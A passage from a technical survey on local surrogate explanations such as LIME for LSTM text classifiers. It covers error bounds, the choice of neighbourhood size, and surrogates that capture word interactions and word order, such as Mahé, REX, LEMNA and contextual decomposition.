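Join the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long list $x$ of $D$ numbers, and let $f(x)$ be the LSTM's probability. The gradient at the original text $x_0$ gives a linear surrogate:

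$$g(x) = f(x_0) + \nabla f(x_0) \cdot (x - x_0)$$

To see how wrong $g$ can be, move away from $x_0$ in a straight line. Suppose the slope of $f$ along any such line never changes faster than a rate $L$, which is a bound on the curvature. After a distance $t$, the slope of $f$ differs from its starting value by at most $Lt$. The surrogate keeps the starting slope throughout, so its error grows at a rate of at most $Lt$. Adding this up from 0 to $r$ gives the Taylor bound:

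$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le \int_0^r L t \, dt = \frac{L}{2} r^2$$

An LSTM has a finite $L$ on any bounded region because $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ are smooth. Finding a good value for $L$ is harder, because the network applies the same update at every word and the curvature can build up.

Halving the radius $r$ reduces the bound to a quarter, but it also divides the volume of the region by $2^D$. The film-review network represents each word with 300 numbers, so a ten-word sentence has $D = 3{,}000$, and halving the radius divides the volume by about $10^{903}$.

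Volume alone exaggerates the loss of reach, because real sentences are isolated points in this space. Each word has one fixed embedding, so the nearest other sentence of the same length differs by one word, replaced with a close neighbour. Suppose that sentence is at a distance of 1 and $L$ is 2. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the radius must be at most 0.1, and a ball of that size contains no real sentence except the original. At a distance of 1, the bound is also 1, which guarantees almost nothing about a probability. The bound describes the worst case, so the surrogate may still be accurate at that distance, but its accuracy there would need to be checked.

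Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, derive a cruder bound that doesn't need the curvature. If $f$ changes by at most $l$ per unit of distance and the surrogate has weights $\alpha$, the error at distance $r$ is at most $r(l + \lVert\alpha\rVert)$. An error of at most $\bar\theta$ is therefore certain within this radius:

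$$r = \frac{\bar\theta}{l + \lVert\alpha\rVert}$$

In another constructed test, the right size for the region depends on the number of features, $d$. Near the origin, the function rises with a slope of 1 in every feature, while the surrogate has a slope of 0.75. These small differences add up when many features change together, so the error is $0.25dw$ in the corner of a box that extends a distance $w$ in each direction. Keeping the error to 0.25 therefore requires $w \le 1/d$, which is 0.1 for ten features and 0.0001 for 10,000.

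### Two words and four texts

Deleting a word is not a small step, so the Taylor bound doesn't help with LIME's perturbations. The invented "This is not bad" example does, with one number changed to simplify the arithmetic. The LSTM's probability of "positive" is 0.9 with both words present, 0.3 with only "not", 0.1 with only "bad", and now 0.5 with neither. Let $n$ be 1 if "not" is present and $b$ be 1 if "bad" is present, and 0 otherwise. One formula gives all four values:

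$$f = 0.5 - 0.2n - 0.4b + 1.0\,nb$$

The last term is the interaction, and it is the only part that a linear model can't copy. Now delete each word independently with probability $p$, and write $q = 1 - p$ for the probability of keeping it. A small $p$ keeps most perturbations close to the full sentence, as a narrow locality weight would. To find the best linear fit, rewrite the product:

$$nb = (n - q)(b - q) + qn + qb - q^2$$

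Because the deletions are independent, $(n-q)(b-q)$ averages to zero and has no correlation with $n$ or $b$. Least squares can't reproduce any of it, so it becomes the error. Everything else is linear and goes into the surrogate:

$$g = (0.5 - q^2) + (q - 0.2)\,n + (q - 0.4)\,b$$

The weight of "bad" is $q - 0.4$, or $0.6 - p$. It therefore depends on how often the perturbations delete words.

To get $R^2$, compare the variance of the linear part with the total variance. A word that stays with probability $q$ has variance $pq$, and the error term has variance $(pq)^2$. After dividing everything by $pq$:

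$$R^2 = \frac{(q-0.2)^2 + (q-0.4)^2}{(q-0.2)^2 + (q-0.4)^2 + pq}$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is $(0.09 + 0.01)/(0.10 + 0.25)$, or 0.29. The other rows follow in the same way:

| Deletion probability $p$ | $R^2$ | Weight of "bad" | Error, both words present | Error, one word present | Error, neither present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
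| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

When both words are removed, leaving "This is", the surrogate's error is $q^2 = (1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.01$, the surrogate outputs −0.48 for this text, while the LSTM outputs 0.5. This error barely affects $R^2$ because only one perturbation in 10,000 removes both words.

In every row, the errors on the four texts add up to 1.0 (apart from rounding, and counting the one-word error twice because two texts have it), because $p^2 + 2pq + q^2 = (p+q)^2 = 1$. This total is also the size of the interaction. For any linear model, the outputs for "both" and "neither" have the same sum as the outputs for "only not" and "only bad". For the LSTM, these sums are 1.4 and 0.4. The surrogate's errors must therefore add up to at least the difference of 1.0, so no linear model can bring all four below 0.25. Shrinking the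 region moves the error onto texts that the perturbations rarely produce, without reducing the total.

The weight of "bad" rises from 0.10, which looks almost negligible, to nearly 0.60. In the other direction, it becomes negative once $p$ exceeds 0.6, because most perturbations that keep "bad" then drop "not". As $p$ approaches 1, the weight approaches −0.4, which is the effect of adding "bad" to "This is". The same kind of sign change occurred in Poyiadzi and colleagues' crescents.

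A surrogate that can only output valid probabilities would avoid the output of −0.48. *LIPEx* (Zhu, Cangelosi and colleagues, 2023) fits such a surrogate to text classifiers by passing linear scores through the same squeezing function as the LSTM's readout. In the two-word example, though, a logistic surrogate that matches the three nearer texts outputs about 0.005 for "This is", where the LSTM outputs about 0.5. This reduces the error from 0.98 to 0.49, but the surrogate still gives a near-certain prediction where the LSTM's is close to even.

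### A perfect score for any classifier

Suppose the region includes only the original text and the texts with one word missing. A text with $d$ distinct words then gives $d + 1$ texts. A linear model has $d + 1$ numbers to choose, a constant and $d$ weights, and it can match all the texts exactly:

$$w_j = f(\text{all words}) - f(\text{all words except } j)$$

The constant is set so that the linear model matches the classifier's output on the full text. $R^2$ is 1, and it would be 1 for any classifier whose outputs vary on these texts, including an untrained LSTM with random weights. For the earlier review, "The plot is not bad but the ending is slow", the linear model has nine parameters and is fitted to nine texts.

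The weights are accurate, since each is exactly the change in the LSTM's output caused by deleting that word from the full sentence. But the perfect score is not evidence that the LSTM behaves linearly near the sentence, because the score would have been perfect even if it did not.

Random deletion with a small $p$ creates nearly the same situation. If each of the eight words in the review is deleted with probability 0.01, 99.7% of the perturbations lose at most one word, so a high $R^2$ is almost inevitable.

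Including every pair of deletions adds 28 texts for the eight-word review, so the surrogate must now fit 37 texts with the same nine parameters. It can now fit poorly, so a good fit would show that most pairs of words hardly interact near this review. For word deletion, this is the smallest region of its kind in which $R^2$ is informative about the LSTM.

Holding back some of the data is the usual protection against a meaningless fit. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, recommend splitting the perturbations into training, validation and test sets, which they believe existing implementations of LIME don't do. However, a split can't help when each perturbation deletes only one word. If the only text without "slow" is in the test set, nothing in the training set determines the weight of "slow". If both sets contain copies of that text, the surrogate is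 tested on text it was fitted to.

The problem also affects methods that fit surrogates to real examples near the input instead of generated ones. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) warns that such explanations can overfit the finite sample they are fitted to. Its bound on how well they generalise includes a "neighborhood disjointedness factor", which grows as the neighbourhoods of different inputs overlap less. Smaller regions overlap less, so each surrogate is fitted to fewer real examples.

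### When a narrower kernel lowers fidelity

So far the perturbations have come from the region itself. LIME instead draws them from a wide area and then gives the distant ones less weight. Fidelity can then fall as the region shrinks, rather than rise as expected.

In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) tested the version of LIME for numerical tables, with its default settings, on a random forest trained to separate two crescents of points. They drew new points uniformly from balls of different sizes around each explained input and measured how well the surrogate matched the forest's labels on them. Agreement was significantly worse in small balls than in large ones. LIME had learned the overall shape of the forest's boundary, so its surrogates for three widely separated points had similar slopes even though the boundary near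 each point was quite different.

Narrowing the kernel improved the average score on the crescents from 0.89 to 0.96. On four real data sets, it changed the score by only −0.02 to +0.03, even though Laugel and colleagues tuned the width for each.

A very narrow kernel causes a different failure. Tan and colleagues proved that LIME's weighting for images is equivalent to deleting each image patch independently, with a probability that depends on the kernel width $\sigma$:

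$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1/\sigma^2}}$$

A width of 1 corresponds to a deletion probability of 0.27, a width of 0.5 to 0.018, and the default width of 0.25 to about one in nine million. These figures don't apply to the text version, which measures distance and draws its perturbations differently. In the two-word example, a deletion probability of 0.018 gives an $R^2$ of about 0.98. But when Tan and colleagues ran LIME on photographs with 2,048 perturbations, $R^2$ was close to zero at widths of both 0.25 and 0.5, because the ridge penalty again dominated the fit.

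Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, found the same collapse in tables of numbers. (Their method is unrelated to the S-LIME of Zhou and colleagues.) For one wine in a standard data set, LIME gave every feature a coefficient of zero at a width of 0.1, because nearly all the sample weight was on the wine itself.

*s-LIME* solves this by drawing the neighbours at the intended distance and counting them equally. For a time series, it divides the series into segments and fades each one towards zero by a random amount, up to a fraction $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the surrogate's weights approach the gradient instead of zero. For a deep convolutional network that classifies time series, average $R^2$ rose from 0.10 to 0.73 on one data set and from 0.44 to 0.87 on another, with each method using its best width.

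A decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere, so a small enough region gives weights of zero, which are correct but useless. Gaudel and colleagues also state that their method can't handle text, because a word can't be partly removed. The method should suit an LSTM that reads river levels or rainfall, although they didn't test one.

In a related experiment that deleted words from the text, Zhu and colleagues found that the features LIPEx selected stayed largely the same when they used only a few perturbations close to the original, while LIME's did not. LIPEx also uses a different surrogate and error measure from LIME, so sampling nearby may not be the only reason for the difference.

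### Choosing the size

There is little agreement on how to choose a region size. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) notes that methods generate their neighbourhoods in various ways and calls for clearer definitions. Published accounts even differ on LIME's default width for tabular data. Laugel and colleagues give it as $0.75\sqrt{d}$, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, and Gaudel and colleagues as 0.75. For $d = 16$ features, these widths are 3.0, about 3.5 and 0.75.

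A default neighbourhood width can be badly wrong for a given problem. *Green LIME* (2025) plots the default neighbourhood for an example with one feature and finds it far too wide. Even a width of 0.5 includes a clearly curved stretch of the function, so the paper uses 0.25.

Laugel and colleagues argue that the centre of the region matters as well as its size. Their method expands a sphere around the input until it finds a point that the classifier labels differently, then samples around that point. On the four real data sets, this raised average local fidelity by 0.10 to 0.18 compared with default LIME. XPROAX, the text generator method from the previous section, does something similar when it starts from texts with the opposite label. A surrogate fitted this way describes what would flip the label, which may differ from what changes the probability near the input. If the LSTM classifies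 a review with very high confidence, the nearest boundary could be far from that review.

Gaudel and colleagues instead choose the size with the highest $R^2$. In their tests on simpler classifiers, where they knew which parts of the series mattered, the surrogates identified the most of those parts at the sizes where $R^2$ peaked. This is good evidence for the rule on time series. In the two-word example, however, $R^2$ keeps rising towards 1 as $p$ shrinks, so the rule would select the smallest region available unless another criterion set a minimum size. OptiLIME, a method by Visani, Bagli and Chesani, uses stability to set this minimum, by looking for a width that balances fidelity against the variation between repeated runs.

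Using a single width for all inputs seems hard to justify for a deep network. Gaudel and colleagues plotted $R^2$ against $\sigma$ for three time series classified by the same convolutional network. The best values of $\sigma$ were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range. For a logistic regression, the same values of $\sigma$ suited every input.

Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *MASALA* and try to remove the width. Their method plots the model's predictions against each feature and divides the plot into stretches where the relationship is roughly linear. The region for an input is the set of training examples that fall in the same stretch as the input on every feature. MASALA fits a linear regression to the model's predictions for those examples. The region is wide where the data are dense and the trend is steady, and narrow where the trend changes often.

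One of their tests used a recurrent network that predicts the air temperature at Heathrow Airport from weather records. They explained 20 predictions and repeated each explanation ten times. The error is the average gap between the surrogate's output and the network's at the explained input. A consistency of 1 means the surrogate's weights were identical in every repeat.

| Method | Error | Consistency |
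|---|---|---|
| LIME, width 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.54 |
| LIME, width 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| LIME, width 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| LIME, width 1.0 | 4.66 | 0.94 |
| MASALA | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At the smallest width, LIME matches the network with zero error, but its weights change a lot from run to run. The zero error means very little because Anwar and colleagues measure it only at the explained input, where a constant that repeats the network's prediction would also score zero. At the largest width, the weights are steady, but the surrogate differs from the network's prediction by 4.66 degrees, which is more than the network's own typical error of 3.04 degrees against the true temperature.

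Steady weights also don't show that the surrogate is faithful to the network. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compares explanations for neighbouring inputs and attributes the linear surrogate's apparent robustness over larger neighbourhoods to its rigidity. A linear model fitted to a wide region can't change much between neighbouring inputs, regardless of how the network behaves there.

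In a second test, an ensemble of decision trees predicted the remaining life of aircraft engines. MASALA's average error was 35.9, while LIME's was at least 67 at every width. A related method with an adjustable width did best at different widths for different engines, which supports the view that no single width suits every case.

Still, MASALA is unlikely to work on bags of words. A word is either present or absent, so its plot has only two columns of points, and a straight line can always pass through the average of each. The method would therefore find one linear stretch per word and put every text in the same region, however strongly the words interact. Requiring a match on every feature can also leave few examples in a region. The Heathrow data had nine features and about 14,000 training records, and dividing each feature into just three stretches would give 19,683 possible combinations.

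Dhurandhar and colleagues take an existing explanation and a minimum fidelity, and search for the largest box around the input in which the explanation meets that minimum. Their algorithm samples points in a box and compares the surrogate with the model at each one. If every point passes, it tries a bigger box, at first by doubling the width. If any point fails, it tries a size between the last success and the failure. Because the algorithm checks only sampled points, it can miss a small area where the surrogate fails, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. On a set of home-loan applications, reusing each explanation throughout its box took less than 20% as many queries as LIME.

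They tested images and tables, but the equivalent for text is the largest number of deleted words at which the surrogate stays within a chosen error. In the two-word example, with a tolerance of 0.1, the surrogate for $p = 0.01$ meets this limit with one deletion but not with two. Reporting that the surrogate is within 0.1 of the LSTM after any single deletion is more informative than reporting an $R^2$ of 0.99.

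Poyiadzi and colleagues fit surrogates over a range of radii, rather than choosing one, and plot how the accuracy and the weights change. At each radius they fit 500 surrogates to different random samples, so that a user can distinguish a real change from noise. This looks like the best approach for an LSTM, at least when someone has time to read the plot. If the weight for "bad" moves from 0.10 to 0.59 as the radius changes, that is a sign that another word alters the effect of "bad", which no single surrogate would show.

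Common practice is simply to use a single kernel width. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), for example, runs LIME with a width of 0.1 and 200 perturbations per input.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

No method for choosing a region can produce a surrogate that works in every region. Han and colleagues proved this after showing that eight popular explanation methods each find the linear model with the lowest average error over a neighbourhood, given some measure of error. LIME's neighbourhood consists of random deletions that favour texts close to the original. Occlusion deletes one feature at a time, which gives the $d + 1$ texts that a linear model can fit perfectly. The plain gradient uses random noise whose size approaches zero. Two methods can therefore disagree about the same LSTM and each be right about its own neighbourhood.

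The theorem compares a surrogate with the best that any model of its type could do everywhere. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of allowed surrogates, such as all linear models, and let $\ell(f, g, x)$ be the error of $g$ at input $x$. The distance between the classifier and the whole set is

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, x)$$

The quantity $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate can achieve. In the two-word example, it is 0.25. By the theorem, however well a surrogate $g^*$ fits one neighbourhood of an input, its largest error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ in some other neighbourhood of that input.

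The proof uses a neighbourhood that stretches from the original input to the input where $g^*$ has its largest error. The largest error in this neighbourhood is then the largest error of $g^*$ anywhere, which can't be smaller than $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, the lowest worst-case error that any allowed surrogate achieves. For example, the surrogate fitted at $p = 0.01$ is within 0.01 of the LSTM as long as at least one of the two words remains, but its largest error rises to 0.98, well above 0.25, in a neighbourhood that includes "This is".

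If the classifier is itself linear, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem rules nothing out, since one surrogate can be right everywhere. For an LSTM, the theorem establishes only that there is some neighbourhood where the surrogate fits badly. The worst input could be a string of words that nobody would write, and a user might reasonably ignore it. One method can also still beat another on a neighbourhood that both are meant to describe. The theorem does support the narrower conclusion Han and colleagues draw, that there is no point in looking for the best explanation without first specifying the neighbourhood.

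This affects which methods score best in their experiments. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from national statistics, and explained its predictions for 100 data points. They tested each explanation by changing the features it ranked as least important and measuring how far the prediction moved, which should be only a little if the explanation is good. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, Occlusion and three similar methods did best. When they added a little random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Comparing explanations of an LSTM by deleting words is therefore likely to favour methods that also delete words.

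## What a weighted list of words misses in an LSTM

Two linear surrogates can each be accurate near their own sentence and still give the same word opposite weights. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives an example from an LSTM that classifies the sentiment of reviews. The LSTM labelled a sentence containing "not bad" as positive and a similar one containing "not good" as negative. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in the first sentence and a negative weight in the second. A reader who saw only the first explanation would probably expect "not" to make the second sentence more positive too.

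Each weight correctly describes the LSTM near one sentence, and shrinking the regions would not remove the disagreement. Both explanations omit that the effect of "not" depends on the adjective, an interaction that a linear model over word presence can't represent. Ribeiro and colleagues propose replacing the list of weights with a rule that names both words. Other researchers have used more expressive surrogates or analyzed the LSTM's internal workings.

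### Interactions as extra terms

Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Can I trust you more?*, give an exact definition of an interaction. Let $g$ be the joint effect of a set $I$ of features. The features interact if no choice of functions $\delta_i$ satisfies

$$g(x_I) = \sum_{i \in I} \delta_i(x_{I \setminus \{i\}})$$

where $\delta_i$ may use every feature in the set except feature $i$. For "not" and "bad", this means that no function of "not" alone plus a function of "bad" alone reproduces what the two words do together. Their method, Mahé, starts from a linear surrogate like LIME's and adds one term for each of $K$ interactions:

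$$\phi_K(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x_{I_k})$$

The method also allows each feature to have a curved effect. This is useful for ages or temperatures, but it adds nothing for a bag of words, where each feature is 0 or 1, so only the joint terms can improve the fit.

Finding the interactions is hard because a sentence with 30 distinct words has 435 pairs and over a billion possible groups. Mahé trains a small neural network to reproduce the classifier's outputs on the perturbations, then inspects the weights in that network's first layer. Features with strong weights into the same hidden unit are likely to interact, and the method ranks these groups by strength. This needs only one training run, but the explanation then depends on a second opaque network. If the small network fits badly, it can miss an interaction that the LSTM uses.

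Mahé keeps the original word weights fixed and fits the interaction terms to the remaining error. Each word then has the same weight in explanations at every level of detail, but the weights can look odd. In the two-word example with half the words deleted, "bad" would keep its weight of +0.10, whereas fitting all the terms together would give it −0.40. Both versions would match the LSTM perfectly, but only the −0.40 weight shows that "bad" on its own lowers the output. Tsang and colleagues also warn that interactions found in a wide region can involve too many features to be informative.

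Interactions can also help explain an LSTM's errors. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) describes a positive film review that an LSTM classified as negative because it missed the interaction between "never" and "fails". Negative weights on the two words would show that each lowered the output, but not that the LSTM had failed to combine them.

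### Adding word order

A product of "not" and "bad" still ignores order, so it has the same value in "good, not bad" as in "bad, not good". Liu and Zhang (2022), in *REX*, give the surrogate features for position and distance. A feature for a pair of words is 1 if both words occur and the distance between them meets a condition, such as

$$\exists\, j, k: \quad x_j = \text{"not"}, \quad x_k = \text{"bad"}, \quad k - j \ge 1$$

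which is true whenever "bad" comes somewhere after "not". Single words can have a similar feature, for example that "but" occurs at the third position or later. Liu and Zhang's example is "I hate that man but love her", which a classifier labelled positive, although it labelled "but I hate that man loves her" negative.

The distance between words can matter as much as their order. "He never fails in any exam" is positive, while "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" is negative. In both sentences "fails" comes after "never", but the two words are adjacent only in the first.

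LIME usually perturbs a text by deleting words. The remaining words stay in their original order, so these perturbations could reveal little about order. REX therefore also swaps neighbouring words, and in the sentiment tests it used a language model to replace words with others that fit the context. The LSTM receives each altered text, and the linear surrogate receives a list of zeros and ones that now includes the new features. LIME fits the surrogate's weights as before.

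In one example, a transformer classified "Bob is not a bad boy" as positive, and LIME gave both "not" and "bad" high positive weights. REX gave both words negative weights and gave the largest positive weight to the feature for "not" coming before "bad". REX's description is much better because it also explains why "Bob is a bad boy" is negative.

Liu and Zhang tested REX on an LSTM trained on film reviews, a sentiment transformer, and a recurrent network that detects anomalies in heart recordings. For each test input, they generated 10,000 perturbations and used the surrogate to predict the network's label for each one. They counted a perturbation as covered if the surrogate's output was more than 0.1 from zero for sentiment, or more than 0.05 from zero for anomalies. Precision was the share of covered perturbations for which the sign of that output matched the network's label.

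| Network | Coverage, LIME | Coverage, LIME with REX | Precision, LIME | Precision, LIME with REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment LSTM | 10.0% | 46.3% | 75.4% | 80.1% |
| Anomaly-detection network | 8.2% | 30.7% | 75.3% | 88.1% |
| Sentiment transformer | 10.0% | 51.1% | 80.1% | 95.6% |

The LSTM figures are averages over 2,210 sentences, but the anomaly test had only nine inputs. The average time per LSTM explanation rose from 25 to 43 seconds.

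A surrogate could raise its coverage just by having larger weights, since more of its outputs would then pass the threshold. Larger weights can't fully explain the increase here, because precision rose too, and larger weights alone would tend to bring in more doubtful cases. A bigger concern is that the test perturbations came from REX's own procedure, which swaps words. Ordinary LIME had no features for word order, so it couldn't represent some of the changes in the test.

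It is also unclear how much of the gain came from order. A feature that requires "not" before "bad" is 1 only if both words are present, so it also captures their interaction. A fairer comparison would include a surrogate with unordered word pairs. Either kind of pair makes the list longer. A sentence of 20 distinct words has 190 pairs, and few people would read that many extra weights.

### A mixture of lines

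LEMNA keeps the original features but replaces the single linear model with several. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) designed it for computer security, where a wrong explanation of a single byte can mislead an analyst. They tested it mainly on finding where each function starts in a compiled program. A compiler turns a program's functions into one long run of bytes, so anyone analysing the program without its source code must first locate these starting points.

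Guo and colleagues trained bidirectional recurrent networks, which read a sequence in both directions, to find these starts in 2,200 programs. The networks received up to 200 bytes at a time and gave each byte a probability of being a function start. There was one network for each of four compiler settings, from O0 (no optimisation) to O3 (the most). All four had precision and recall above 98.5% on this task. (Here precision has its usual meaning, the share of reported starts that were real.)

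As in LIME, the perturbations blank out random features of the input. LEMNA then fits a mixture of $K$ linear regressions to the network's outputs:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k (\beta_k x + \epsilon_k)$$

Each component has its own list of weights $\beta_k$, its own noise $\epsilon_k$, and a share $\pi_k$ of the mixture. A further constraint, called the fused lasso, limits how much the weights of neighbouring features can differ:

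$$\sum_{j=2}^{M} |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S$$

where $M$ is the number of features. The fitting procedure starts from a guess and then repeats two steps. It assigns each perturbation to a component, and then it refits each component to its own perturbations under the constraint. Once the components settle, LEMNA picks the one that best approximates the network near the original input and reports the features with the largest weights. For the function-start networks, Guo and colleagues used 500 perturbations, six components and $S = 0.0001$.

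That value of $S$ is surprisingly small. Taken literally, it keeps all 200 weights of a component within 0.0001 of each other, so the ranking of bytes depends on tiny differences. The software may use the number differently. Raising it tenfold hardly changed the results.

If the shares $\pi_k$ are the same for every input, the mixture's average output is also just a single linear model, $\left(\sum_k \pi_k \beta_k\right) x$. Several linear models can fit better than one only if there is a rule for which one applies to each perturbation. During fitting, an ordinary mixture model assigns perturbations partly based on the network's output, which isn't available for a new input until the network has been run on it.

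This affects how to read LEMNA's fidelity results. Guo and colleagues explained each test input, compared the surrogate's output for that input with the network's, and computed the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference:

| Compiler setting | LIME | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|
| O0 | 0.178 | 0.010 |
| O1 | 0.153 | 0.020 |
| O2 | 0.153 | 0.011 |
| O3 | 0.175 | 0.011 |

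LEMNA's errors are roughly 8 to 17 times smaller. But the comparison appears to use only the inputs being explained, so a low error means little, as in the Heathrow temperature test. If the calculation also used whichever component came closest to the network's known output, a low error would be almost guaranteed.

The feature tests are better evidence, because they check the selected bytes on the network itself. Guo and colleagues used three of them:

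- They blanked out the selected bytes. If these bytes mattered, the network should no longer give the original label. After removing LEMNA's top five, it kept the label in at most 25% of cases.
- They copied the selected bytes into a random input with the opposite label. With 25 bytes at O0, the network gave the copied bytes' original label in 93.9% of cases.
- They kept the selected bytes and filled the rest of the input with random values. Five bytes were enough to preserve the label in 85% to 90% of cases.

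LEMNA beat LIME by a wide margin on all three. Five bytes are 2.5% of a full sequence, so LEMNA found bytes that the networks relied on. Many of these bytes also made sense to experts. For example, at O0, 95% of functions begin with the bytes 55 89 e5, which save an old memory address and set a new one. LEMNA marked the bytes after 55 as the reason the network recognised the start of such a function.

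The explanations also helped to correct mistakes. In one case, a network had missed a function start because of two earlier bytes that usually occur in the middle of a function. Guo and colleagues copied such inputs, replaced the five most misleading bytes with random values, and retrained the networks. At O2, missed starts fell from 107 to 59 and falsely detected starts from 129 to 62. This result fits the explanation, but adding copies with other bytes changed might also have reduced the errors.

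It is less clear that LEMNA would solve the problem with "not". Its fused lasso gives neighbouring features similar weights, which suits compiler patterns because they are short runs of adjacent bytes. Guo and colleagues expect the same constraint to pick out phrases such as "not worth the price". But giving "not" and "bad" the same positive weight is close to what LIME already does. The two words would appear together on the list, but their effects would still add rather than interact, so "bad" would still count as positive evidence in the surrogate when "not" is absent.

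### Splines and soft trees

More recent surrogates bend instead of switching between lines. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) uses multivariate adaptive regression splines, which are weighted sums of hinge functions. A hinge such as $(x - t)_+$ is zero until $x$ reaches $t$, then rises in a straight line. Hinges at different values let the surrogate be steep in one range of a feature and flat in another, and products of hinges can represent interactions.

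HF-LIME also draws its perturbations at the intended distances from the input, as *s-LIME* does. An earlier method, LEMON, samples in the same way but fits a linear model instead of splines, so its results help separate the effect of the sampling from that of the splines. Compared with LIME, the average error was 47% lower with LEMON and 65% lower with HF-LIME. Most of the improvement therefore came from better sampling, and the rest from the splines.

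The tests used five tabular data sets and three classifiers, none of them recurrent. The splines didn't always have the lowest error. On breast-cancer data with a neural network and LIME's default width, HF-LIME's error was 0.287, compared with 0.228 for LEMON and 0.985 for LIME.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, from March 2026, fits an ordinary decision tree to the perturbations and converts it into a small neural network. At each test, the converted tree uses the smooth function $\tanh(\gamma u)$, where $u$ is the distance from the test's threshold, instead of sending an input entirely left or right. Further training then adjusts the thresholds and outputs to match the classifier. The experiments use this method to explain a network with four hidden layers on eight data sets, which the paper also treats as tables. Stability is measured as the similarity of the explanations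 across repeated runs, where 1 means identical relative weights.

| Data set | $R^2$, linear | $R^2$, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The neural tree had the higher $R^2$ on seven of the eight data sets, sometimes by a lot. The linear surrogate had the higher $R^2$ on Ames Housing, probably because the network's output there was close to a sum of separate effects, which is easy for a linear model to represent but hard for a tree. A tree may need a separate leaf for each of 1,024 combinations to represent ten yes-or-no features that each add a different amount.

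Both methods make the surrogate harder to read. A person can follow an ordinary tree from test to test. This would work well for "not bad", because the tree could test for "not", then for "bad", and give each combination its own output. In the softened tree, an input goes partly down both branches at every test, so no single path gives the exact output. The paper argues that readers can still trace a path, but it doesn't test this with people.

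Both methods can shorten their explanations to one number per feature. HF-LIME sums the coefficients of the terms that involve a feature, and the neural-tree paper defines its explanation as the gradient of the tree. This makes the fidelity scores easy to misread. The high $R^2$ on California Housing is for the whole tree, but a reader of the explanation would see a weighted list, and nobody measured how well that list alone predicts the network. LEMNA has a similar gap because it fits six components and reports one.

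It is unclear how much these surrogates would help with an LSTM on text. The first paper leaves time series to future work, and the second leaves text. Splines would lose most of their advantage on a bag of words, because a hinge on a feature that is only 0 or 1 is a straight line. The products would still be useful, and are essentially the interaction terms of Tsang and colleagues. Trees seem more promising for short phrases.

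### Splitting the LSTM's memory by phrase

Contextual decomposition, the method of Murdoch and colleagues, needs no perturbations. It uses the LSTM's own weights to divide each state into two parts:

$$c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c, \qquad h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

Someone first chooses a phrase. The $\beta$ parts hold what comes from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ parts hold everything that involves other words, including their interactions with the phrase. After the last word, the readout becomes

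$$p = \text{SoftMax}(W\beta_T + W\gamma_T)$$

so $W\beta_T$ is the phrase's score. It enters the readout in the same way as a term in a logistic regression.

To follow the two parts through the network, the method has to split $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ as well. It does so by adding the inputs one at a time, recording how much each one changes the output, and averaging over all possible orders. With two inputs, the share of the first is

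$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big([\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)] + [\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)]\big)$$

In the toy cell described earlier, "bad" adds −1 to the candidate content and a preceding "not" adds 2, so the candidate is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. Adding "bad" first changes the value from 0 to −0.76, while adding it after "not" changes the value from 0.96 to 0.76, a difference of −0.20. The average is −0.48, and the same calculation gives +1.24 for "not". The two shares add up to 0.76, so the combined value is positive even though the share for "bad" is negative.

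The gates then multiply such sums, and the method sorts the resulting products. For a word inside the phrase, the part of the old memory that stays with the phrase is

$$\beta_t^f = f_t^{\text{phrase}} \odot \beta_{t-1}^c$$

where $f_t^{\text{phrase}}$ adds up the forget gate's shares from the current word, from the phrase's part of the hidden state and from the constant $b_f$. The part of the forget gate that comes from outside words also multiplies $\beta_{t-1}^c$, but that product goes to $\gamma$. New content follows a similar rule. If the chosen phrase is "bad", a product of its input gate with the content from "not" counts as outside influence. If the phrase is "not bad", the same product belongs to the phrase. The interaction between the two words is then the score of "not bad" minus the scores of "not" and "bad".

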